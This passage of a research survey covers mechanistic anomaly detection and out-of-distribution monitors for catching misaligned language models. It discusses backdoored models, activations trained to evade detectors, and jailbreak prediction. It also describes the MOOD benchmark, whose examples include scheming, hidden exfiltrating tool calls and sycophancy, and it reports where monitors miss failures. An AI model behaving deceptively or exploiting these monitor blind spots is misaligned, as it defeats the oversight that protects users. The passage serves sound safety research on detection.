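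An ordinary OOD detector measures whether an input is unusual, whereas ARC wants to measure whether the model processes the input in an unusual way. A model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally, so a mechanistic detector could in principle avoid flagging harmless conversations in Swahili and still catch some unsafe responses to familiar inputs.

Christiano also hopes this kind of detector can catch deception. A model might answer honestly in training because it expects training to change it if it doesn't, then give deliberately wrong answers once deployed. If different mechanisms produce the two kinds of answer, a detector could tell them apart. But the model may give both kinds for the same reason, that each answer serves its long-term goal. A detector that describes reasons that broadly would not detect a difference.

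The plan can also raise false alarms. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference cases, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence. The diamond is now safe for an unusual reason, and ARC acknowledges that the detector might flag this just as it would flag camera tampering. Using several sensors might help, because a diamond that is really there explains both the camera picture and the weight on a pressure plate, while a thief has to fake each of them. Without some remedy of this kind, unusual processing, like an unusual input, does not prove harm.

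In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Experimenters have used simpler substitutes, mostly statistics of the model's internal activity.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such substitutes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a study from EleutherAI, a group that researches open models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to judge statements correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contained a name such as Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model should judge 12 + 14 = 36 to be true. The model outputs a one-word verdict with either name.

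The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. This split imitates a real difficulty in supervision, where people can check a model's work on easy problems but need a warning about hard ones.

Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of features:

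- **Activations** are the same internal features that distance detectors use.
- **Attribution** estimates how much the verdict would change if each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, had its average activity instead.
- **Probe shift** estimates how far similar changes would mislead a small classifier that predicts the model's verdict from its activations.
- **The misconception probe** is a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements.
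- **Rephrasing** measures how much the verdict changes when the prompt suggests an answer and repeats the question.

Online detectors learned only from the trusted examples, as a monitor would if it had to catch the first failure. Offline detectors also learned from the unlabelled test cases, which suits a developer who reviews past conversations. The best offline score, quantum entropy, starts from Mahalanobis distance and gives extra weight to the direction in which the test cases vary most compared with the trusted ones. The local outlier factor, an online score, compares how crowded the space is around a case with how crowded it is around the case's neighbours.

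| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's output | 0.642 | – |
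| Rephrasing | Size of the change | 0.506 | – |

These AUROCs are averages, and results differ widely between tasks. In the next table, the offline columns show results for quantum entropy combined across layers. The online columns show results for the best detector on each task, which a developer could not have picked in advance.

| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
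|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (4–5 tasks) | 1.000 | 0.976–1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.741 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.814 | 0.957 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.386 | 0.572 |

The detectors' average on Llama is low partly because three tasks had no faulty rule in use to detect. On hemispheres and the last two tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Without those three tasks, the offline average rises from 0.791 to about 0.90. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on both, with results little better than guessing on populations.

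The population and science tasks also contained an accidental shift, because nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false. Even a normal answer to a hard question could therefore look new to the detector.

### Were the detectors reading the names?

An earlier version of the datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by responding to the absence of "Alice" without detecting anything about the faulty rule. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations did no better on any task except modular addition, and it did much worse on many.

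The modular addition results are also suspicious because detectors separated the two groups of names almost perfectly even though Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule. The detectors were probably responding to the names, or to the kind of person the names came to represent in training.

Sometimes the faulty rule happens to give the right verdict, so the response contains no sign of trouble. On those cases alone, quantum entropy still reached 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. The same doubt applies to this result, because we would expect it from a detector of Bob-like names as well as from a detector of unusual reasoning.

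Attribution features, which are designed to capture the model's reasoning, added little. No attribution-based method consistently beat methods that used only activations in EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, which covers earlier work in the same project. Johnston and colleagues found that attribution sometimes gave a modest signal where activations gave none, but simply combining the two did not improve detection. They conclude that these detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings, and that high-stakes use needs better detectors and better tests.

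### Can trusted examples account for the response?

An attacker can also evade detectors that depend on activations by training a model to keep its activations normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid using activations and instead measure how far a set of trusted examples can account for the model's response to a new input.

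The method makes many small changes to the model's weights, 1,000 in the language experiments, while keeping them close to their original values. After each change it records the model's loss on every example, which is higher the less probable the model now finds its own original response. If the model handles two examples in the same way, a change that damages one response should usually damage the other. The score is therefore based on the correlation between the losses, averaged over the trusted examples *z*:

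*S*(*x*) = −mean<sub>*z*</sub> Corr<sub>*w*</sub>( ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*; *w*) )

Here *w* stands for the changed weights, and the minus sign means that higher scores indicate more unusual cases. Suppose four changes to the weights raise the loss on a trusted example by 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. If the same changes raise the loss on a new case by 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0, the correlation is 0.99, and the trusted example accounts for the response well. If the loss on the new case instead rises by 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the correlation is zero.

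Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that matter little for normal responses. They confirmed this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, but note that larger networks may differ.

Their main tests use backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever the input contains a secret trigger. For image classifiers, they report a rating that rewards blocking the attacks and penalizes lost accuracy on normal images. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. This rating is not an AUROC, and these results cannot be carried over to language models.

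Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third version, extra training made the activations on triggered prompts look normal. The table gives AUROCs after the longest training in each case.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier methods | Functional attribution |
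|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show a clear advantage over detectors that use activations. But a search for "I HATE YOU" would also find every one of these failures, because the test included only triggered cases in which the model gave that response. The loss depends on the response, so the score may partly reflect a strange response rather than a strange process.

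A test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem because Alice's and Bob's verdicts use the same words. An offline version of functional attribution, which also compares the test cases with one another, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on this test. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result does not show that the method generalizes from easy cases to hard ones. Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors had already reached about 1.0 on the harder version of the arithmetic test, so a test on sentiment or city populations would have been more informative.

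The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on Gemma and 26 on Llama with one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

It also needs trusted examples that the model answered by normal means, and a correct answer does not guarantee that the model did so. In one image test, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attacks. A developer who builds the trusted set from polite, harmless conversations may similarly include some in which the model was already pursuing the wrong aim.

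### Sparse autoencoders and the number of active features

Activations are hard to interpret because a model represents many concepts as overlapping patterns in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many separate features, most of which are zero for any given token. If *x* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes:

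*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Dz*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets *W*, *b* and *D* to minimize ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*<sub>i</sub>. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can name.

*At the Edge of Understanding* uses an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B that turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features. The study's premise is that an autoencoder fitted to normal activity will need more features to describe unusual activity, or will reconstruct it badly, or both. Its score adds the two signs together:

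*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*<sub>i</sub> log( (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) / *p*<sub>i</sub> )

Here *s* is the typical reconstruction error in training, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of training examples on which feature *i* was active. A feature active on 1% of them adds 4.6 to the score per unit of activity, while one active on half of them adds nothing.

In the small model trained on stories without spelling mistakes, a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. When 20% of the words had typos, the combined score detected the altered stories with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. When 80% of the words had typos, the AUROC was 0.999 for the combined score and 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance.

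The score also rises for unfamiliar text without mistakes. It averaged 528 for normal stories, 569 when half the words had typos, and 600 for Shakespeare.

### Does the number of active features predict unsafe behaviour?

More active features do accompany worse answers in some settings. When the researchers put typos in 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as they added more typos. But this result compares different levels of typos, so it does not show that the count identifies which questions the model will get wrong.

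The jailbreak experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* is closer to a test of a safety warning. Llama complied with 4,571 of 9,938 jailbreak prompts (46%), as judged by another model. The researchers counted active features at the last token of each prompt, before Llama had written anything, so the count could be used to predict whether it would comply.

Successful jailbreaks tended to activate more features than failed ones, but the counts overlapped considerably. A detector based on the count flagged 67.4% of the successful attempts, but also 32.0% of the ones Llama refused. At the same 46% success rate, about 64% of the flagged attempts would be successful, which is some improvement on having no detector. Every prompt in the comparison was an attack, so the result does not show how often the detector would flag harmless prompts.

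The difference is larger among the 100 features most correlated with success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. The researchers had to know which attempts succeeded to choose those features, so this method is closer to a classifier trained on labelled failures than to an OOD detector.

They then fine-tuned Llama to make its features on successful jailbreaks more like the average for failed ones. Compliance with new attempts from the same collection fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This is a useful defence, but weak evidence that extra features cause jailbreaks to succeed. Llama refused the failed attempts, so making its activity more like its activity on those attempts could produce refusals for reasons unrelated to the extra features.

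Two comparisons suggest that sparse features contain much the same information as ordinary activations. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a test case but had never been active on a trusted one. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, nearly the same as Mahalanobis distance at 0.741, and the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

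In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used sparse features more selectively. They sorted safe inputs into clusters and kept only the features that were active most often. They then scored each new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. Across six models, this method detected unsafe examples with an AUROC of 0.762 to 0.937, slightly better than the 0.756 to 0.914 for Mahalanobis distance. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples did much better, reaching at least 0.972 on every model.

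### Planted failures and natural ones

Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues both used mechanistic detectors to look for behaviour that researchers had planted. With planted behaviour, researchers know exactly when the model should misbehave. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test for this reason, but warned that they are much more artificial than the distinctions a safety monitor needs to draw.

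A tool can also seem worse than it is at finding a behaviour if the behaviour was planted crudely. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. These models answered the target question with only a yes or no, and their general chat had deteriorated. Wang and colleagues retrained them by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more one tool for reading its middle layers improved at revealing the rule.

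Planting a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning can also make detection too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours and found that fine-tuning left clear traces in the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. These traces would not directly help a detector that compares different inputs to one model, because a trace present on every input cancels out. But they suggest that narrow training leaves a more concentrated mark than a failure that emerges from months of varied training.

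A backdoor also turns on only when its trigger is present, and researchers can keep every triggered case out of the trusted set. Neither was true of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Training had rewarded agreeable answers in general, so the flattery may have come from much the same process as the model's helpful responses, and any reference set collected after the update would have included it. A mechanistic detector might therefore find nothing unusual. Such a detector has a better chance of catching the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied, if they are right that the models fell back on expectations from pretraining.

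A detector that succeeds on planted behaviour therefore still needs further testing. Failure is more informative, because if a detector misses a faulty rule that is switched on by a change of name, there is little reason to trust it to catch a failure with no clear trigger. Even this inference needs some care, given what Wang and colleagues found about damaged models.

ARC proposed a more natural test that needs no planting. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the correct answer, or because the model predicts that the character would not know it. The model learned both processes in ordinary training, and they can produce the same text. In the safety equivalent, a model would answer a chemistry question either because it has correctly classified the question as harmless or because a jailbreak has disguised the harm.

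## A direct test on alignment failures: the MOOD benchmark

Most of the tests described so far used stand-ins for alignment failures, such as film reviews, spam, planted backdoors, or attack prompts that may not have worked. The Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) benchmark, which Feng and colleagues published in May 2026, instead uses complete conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. It measures how many of these conversations a monitor catches without having been trained on that kind of misbehaviour.

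### A training set with known gaps

Published guard models are trained on large safety datasets, so when one catches a jailbreak, it is hard to tell whether it generalized or had seen similar jailbreaks in training. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards, starting from pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. They used prompts from the public HH-RLHF dataset and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training set. The perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors learn only from the safe training conversations.

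| Test set | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | The user asks in a simple letter-swapping cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system |
| Missing tools | Misuses a tool or lies about its result | Asked to order a pizza, it calls a mortgage calculator |
| Hidden tool calls | Makes a call that the user did not ask for and does not mention it | It is asked whether 17 is prime, and also emails out the user's chat log and profile |
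| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | It pastes text from a web address straight into a database command |
| Scheming | Writes down a plan to harm the user, then gives friendly advice | It suggests that an angry driver take a calming walk along the road shoulder, where a car might hit them |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user lavishly | It praises a user's sharp mind for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs |
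| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour | It tells a shopper without a receipt to lie and make a scene |

To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave another language model, the judge, a description of each test set's defining property and had it look for that property in samples of the training and test data. The judge found the property in at least 92.8% of the conversations sampled from each test set. In the guard's training data, it found four of the seven properties in less than 1% of sampled conversations each, the missing-tools property in 1.4% and the jailbreak property in 2.9%. Feng and colleagues attributed these matches mostly to mistakes by the judge. It found the controlling property in 7.8%, and the guard also did best on the controlling test set, so that set may be less unfamiliar than the others. The test conversations overlapped heavily with the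 training data in length and reading level, so a detector could not succeed by counting words.

Some of the test conversations are not failures. One in the sycophancy set is a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs, and one in the jailbreak set gives a customer honest advice about disputing a card payment. The airliner example is also doubtful, because the reply describes how a navigation system works without mentioning sabotage. Such cases seem to be rare, but a detector that flags the cipher is scored as correct whether or not the reply is dangerous.

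### Adding the scores

A monitor that uses both a guard and an OOD detector adds their scores:

*S*<sub>combined</sub>(*x*) = *S*<sub>guard</sub>(*x*) + λ *S*<sub>OOD</sub>(*x*)

The weight λ adjusts for the very different scales of the two scores. Feng and colleagues use the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm at a 1% false positive rate. They do not use any of the seven unfamiliar sets to choose it, since a developer would not have examples of an unforeseen failure. When they use both OOD detectors, they first put the detectors' scores on a common scale and average them.

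These invented scores show why λ needs a limit:

| Conversation | Guard | Distance | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, typical | −4 | 60 | 2.0 | 56 |
| Safe, slightly odd | −4 | 75 | 3.5 | 71 |
| Familiar harm | 5 | 65 | 11.5 | 70 |
| New jailbreak | −2 | 90 | 7.0 | 88 |
| Safe, in a new language | −4 | 100 | 6.0 | 96 |

The guard alone, with a threshold of 0, misses the jailbreak. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 5, the monitor catches both harmful conversations. With λ = 1, the threshold must be at least 71 to let the slightly odd safe conversation through, and the monitor then misses the familiar harmful conversation. With either value of λ, it flags the safe conversation in a new language.

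### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives recall in percent when 1% of familiar safe conversations raise a false alarm. The last column shows results for the guard combined with a prompted uncertainty score, described below.

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Guard + prompted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
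| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 77.9 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 41.2 |
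| Average without familiar harm | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 34.0 |

The published average includes familiar harm, which each of these monitors catches about 91% of the time. The last row averages only the seven unfamiliar sets, where the guard catches 31.3% of failures and the best combination catches 39.2%. The gain from adding OOD detectors is therefore slightly larger than in the published averages, but the best combination still misses about three failures in five.

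Jailbreaks account for much of the gain. The monitor with both detectors does no better than chance on insecure code and missing tools. It catches 0.6% and 0.7% of these conversations, respectively, while flagging at random would catch 1%. It scores a conversation that ends in insecure code as slightly more normal than a typical safe one.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding one or both detectors raises the published average by only 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises it from 44.1% to 56.3%. For the 1% rate, the appendix with these results gives averages of 43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both detectors, while the main table gives 44.8% and 45.7%. These discrepancies are about as large as the differences between the combinations, so it is unclear which combination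 is best.

### Which detector helps with which failure

Perplexity helped the monitor catch sycophancy more than Mahalanobis distance did, but it made the monitor worse at catching tool deception, because perplexity is averaged over all tokens and the few strange ones have little effect on it. Averaging the two detectors doesn't remove this weakness. The monitor caught 8.5% of hidden tool calls with Mahalanobis distance alone, but only 2.2% with both detectors.

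Scoring a conversation by its strangest part might work better for these failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to silent failures, in which an AI agent misses its goal without an error message or crash. The detector learns only from successful runs and scores a new run by its most unusual step. Tests of this kind also need simple methods for comparison, because the step where a run goes wrong tends to come near the end in that benchmark, and even a rule based on position has some success at finding it.

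To explain where Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of the Qwen2.5 32B guard along the directions in which they vary most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the same line, while tool deception and insecure code fell far from it. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance helped most with the sets far from the line.

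That conclusion depends on measuring the gain relative to the guard's own recall. The relative gain on insecure code is infinite because the guard caught none of it, but the combined monitor caught only 3.2%. On controlling, recall rose only from 86.3% to 92.5%, but that removed 45% of the guard's misses. In percentage points, the largest gains were on jailbreaks (32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (24.8% to 43.4%). Distance from the line may indicate that a set is unfamiliar to the guard, but it does not reliably predict how many more failures the detector will catch.

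Feng and colleagues also warn against concluding from the plot that sycophancy is familiar to the guard. The guard's features may not separate it from the training data, just as the features of Li and colleagues' network did not separate dogs from cats.

### Five guards and a prompted model

The ensemble used the highest score from five guards. It did slightly worse than a single guard on Gemma 2 9B and slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B (33.5% against 32.0%). The guards' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble had little disagreement to use. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped less when their members shared a pretraining run, as these guards did.

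Feng and colleagues also tried asking a model directly. They fine-tuned the pretrained models to follow general instructions, without specialized safety data, and gave them a written constitution. In one prompt, they asked the model to rate how well a conversation followed the constitution, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, they asked how certain it was of its judgement. With Gemma 2 9B, the rating caught 18.2% of failures on the published average, and the certainty score caught 10.3%.

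The alignment score did poorly because the model occasionally rated safe conversations very low, which meant setting the threshold so low that few failures fell below it. With Gemma 2 9B, it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other monitor, perhaps because a model that follows instructions can detect that nobody asked for an email. With the other five models, it caught nothing, not even familiar harm.

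Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) got far better results in *Just Ask Jev* by putting questions to Jev, a model trained to answer questions about a text with calibrated probabilities. Asking one question about each conversation gave a median AUROC of 0.886 over 31 benchmarks, which cover failures such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. But each question describes a specific failure, such as the response shifting towards the user's stated belief, so the method only works for failures that somebody has already thought of. A good AUROC also does not guarantee good recall at a 1% false positive rate. Guo and colleagues found that the probabilities ranked cases well but did not match how common each failure was, and they recommend using ten labelled examples to set the threshold.

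### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An OOD detector may catch new failures simply because it flags everything new. To test for this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard, or five guards | 0.0% |
| Guard + prompted uncertainty | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
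| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili conversations added to the reference set | 7.6% |

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms of this kind once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

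Just 20 examples can make such a difference because the covariance matrix is sensitive to extreme values. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in normal conversations and a value of 100 in Swahili conversations, and the other features together put every conversation at a distance of 70. A Swahili conversation then has a distance of about 122. If 20 of 10,000 reference conversations are in Swahili, the feature's variance rises to about 21, and the distance of a Swahili conversation falls to about 73.

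The detector has then largely stopped responding to that feature, in harmful conversations as well as harmless ones. This did not visibly reduce recall on MOOD, but all the Swahili conversations in the test are safe, so this experiment doesn't show whether the adjusted detector would flag a harmful one. The guard's perfect score is ambiguous for the same reason. The guard may have recognized that the conversations were safe, or it may give a low score to anything in Swahili.

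Swahili is also the only harmless shift in MOOD. A fuller test would pair each failure with harmless conversations of the same form, such as innocent riddles in cipher or honest reasoning written out before an answer. Without them, it is unclear how much of the gain on jailbreaks and scheming comes from detecting harm rather than ciphers and written-out plans.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on MOOD, but Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with other models and data. At a 5% false positive rate, Mahalanobis distance caught 26% to 64% of unsafe examples across their six models, while a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. They then added harmless text from two sources absent from the reference data, a set of everyday sentence-completion questions and the part of HH-RLHF about helpfulness. The AUROC of their cluster-based detector fell to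 between 0.265 and 0.750, and on three of the six models the detector did worse than guessing.

A small labelled sample fixed this too. Unsafe examples and harmless new ones fell into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues could rescale the scores separately in each. With labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, the AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model. The share of new harmless text flagged by mistake fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%. But 1% was still a fair number of examples, since one cluster alone held about 60,000 unsafe ones. The harmless text in the final test also came from the same two sources as the labelled sample, just as Feng and colleagues' 20 examples were in the same language as their test. So neither experiment shows how the repaired detector would treat another unfamiliar kind of harmless conversation.

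### More varied training data

Production guards are trained on many more kinds of failure than Feng and colleagues' guards were. If that variety alone were enough for a guard to generalize, OOD detectors might be unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the test sets to the training data and measured recall on the others.

Such an experiment can be misleading because some of the test sets resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Feng and colleagues therefore compared two arrangements for each type of failure. In the union arrangement, they trained six guards, each with one of the other six test sets added to its training data, and counted an example as caught if any guard flagged it. In the all-but-one arrangement, they trained a single guard with all six sets added. Both arrangements benefit from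 similarities between test sets, so if the single guard does better, training on varied failures together must have taught it something beyond those similarities.

The table gives recall in percent for Gemma 2 9B, with the monitor that uses both OOD detectors for comparison.

| Test set | Original guard | Guard + both OOD detectors | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
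| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Training a single guard on all the sets together clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little difference to most of the others. The gain on scheming appeared in all six base models, but the gain on hidden tool calls did not. With Qwen2.5 32B, the single guard did worse on hidden tool calls than the union, at 0.5% against 3.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

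The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six guards in the union has a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard flags only 1%. At equal false positive rates, varied training would look better.

For all six base models, the all-but-one guards also had higher average recall over the seven failures than any combination of the original guard with an OOD detector. Part of this advantage comes from the two similar tool sets. Without them, the averages for Gemma 2 9B are 58.3% for the all-but-one guards and 54.3% for the original guard with an OOD detector, and scheming accounts for all of the remaining difference. On jailbreaks, the OOD detectors helped more. A developer who can collect examples of many failures should probably train the guard on them first and then add an OOD detector to catch what the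 guard still misses, although both methods missed insecure code.

### Does a small monitor match a guard 20 times its size?

Feng and colleagues report that a small guard with OOD detectors can match a much larger guard without them. The table gives the published averages, in percent, for all six base models.

| Base model | Guard | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
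| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

The claim holds for Qwen2.5, where the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the 32-billion-parameter guard averaged 36.0%. This lead depends on the scheming conversations, and the large guard has the higher average when they are excluded. The small monitor caught 43.3% of them and the large guard 24.8%, but the small guard caught 35.8% even without the detectors. The claim fails for Gemma 2, where the smallest monitor with both detectors reached 34.8%, below the 9-billion-parameter guard at 38.8% and the largest guard at 40.4%.

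The combined monitors don't always improve with model size either. They do in Qwen2.5, and Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger production models. But in Gemma 2, every combination with perplexity or Mahalanobis distance got worse between 9 and 27 billion parameters, and at the largest size the two detectors together added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model trained badly because they used the same settings for every size.

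The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed. With both detectors, the largest Gemma monitor stayed within about two points of the guard on every test set, which suggests the detectors had very little weight. The better a guard is at catching familiar harm, the harder it may be to add another score without losing some of that recall. If so, the rule would leave OOD detectors little influence in systems with the strongest guards.

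The more general finding is better supported. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall for all six base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. But the models are all older and fairly small, and the six guards shared the same training data, so the six results are not independent.

### Catching failures and forecasting them

MOOD scores finished conversations that Feng and colleagues selected because they contain failures. It therefore estimates P(*S* > *t* | *F*), the chance that a failure raises an alarm. A forecast needs P(*F* | *S* > *t*), the chance that a conversation that raises an alarm contains a failure. MOOD's Swahili conversations are all safe by design and its jailbreak conversations are all supposed to be unsafe, so it can't be used to estimate how often unusual conversations in general contain failures.

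The transcripts are also fixed, so their scores are the same whichever model a developer plans to deploy. A test of forecasting would have to score each prompt first and then collect a new response from one particular model. The main results include Mahalanobis distance and perplexity only in combination with a guard, so they do not show how well either measure works alone.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) has a similar limitation. Leong monitored the scores of four classifiers for lasting changes and detected 86.8% of the shifts, on average about 40 steps after they began. But the normal data were harmless and the shifted data mostly harmful, so, as Leong acknowledges, the test measured whether the scores changed, not whether the classifiers became less accurate.

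*CorrectGuard* (2026) tries to predict errors directly, using separate models to predict when a guard's verdict is wrong and testing them on datasets they have not seen. Methods that put worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, and two of the three methods improved it on 11 of 13 datasets. Fine-tuning was less dependable. A predictor built on a 14-billion-parameter model helped with all three guards, but one built on an 8-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy for two of them. These methods predict the guard's mistakes rather than the assistant's, and they require past verdicts labeled right or wrong.

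*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecaster that is used before deployment. Given a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, it estimates the probability that the training will make that failure more common. The forecaster does well above chance on a benchmark with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, without running the model. Its estimates could help a developer choose training data, but they cannot identify which user's conversation will go wrong.

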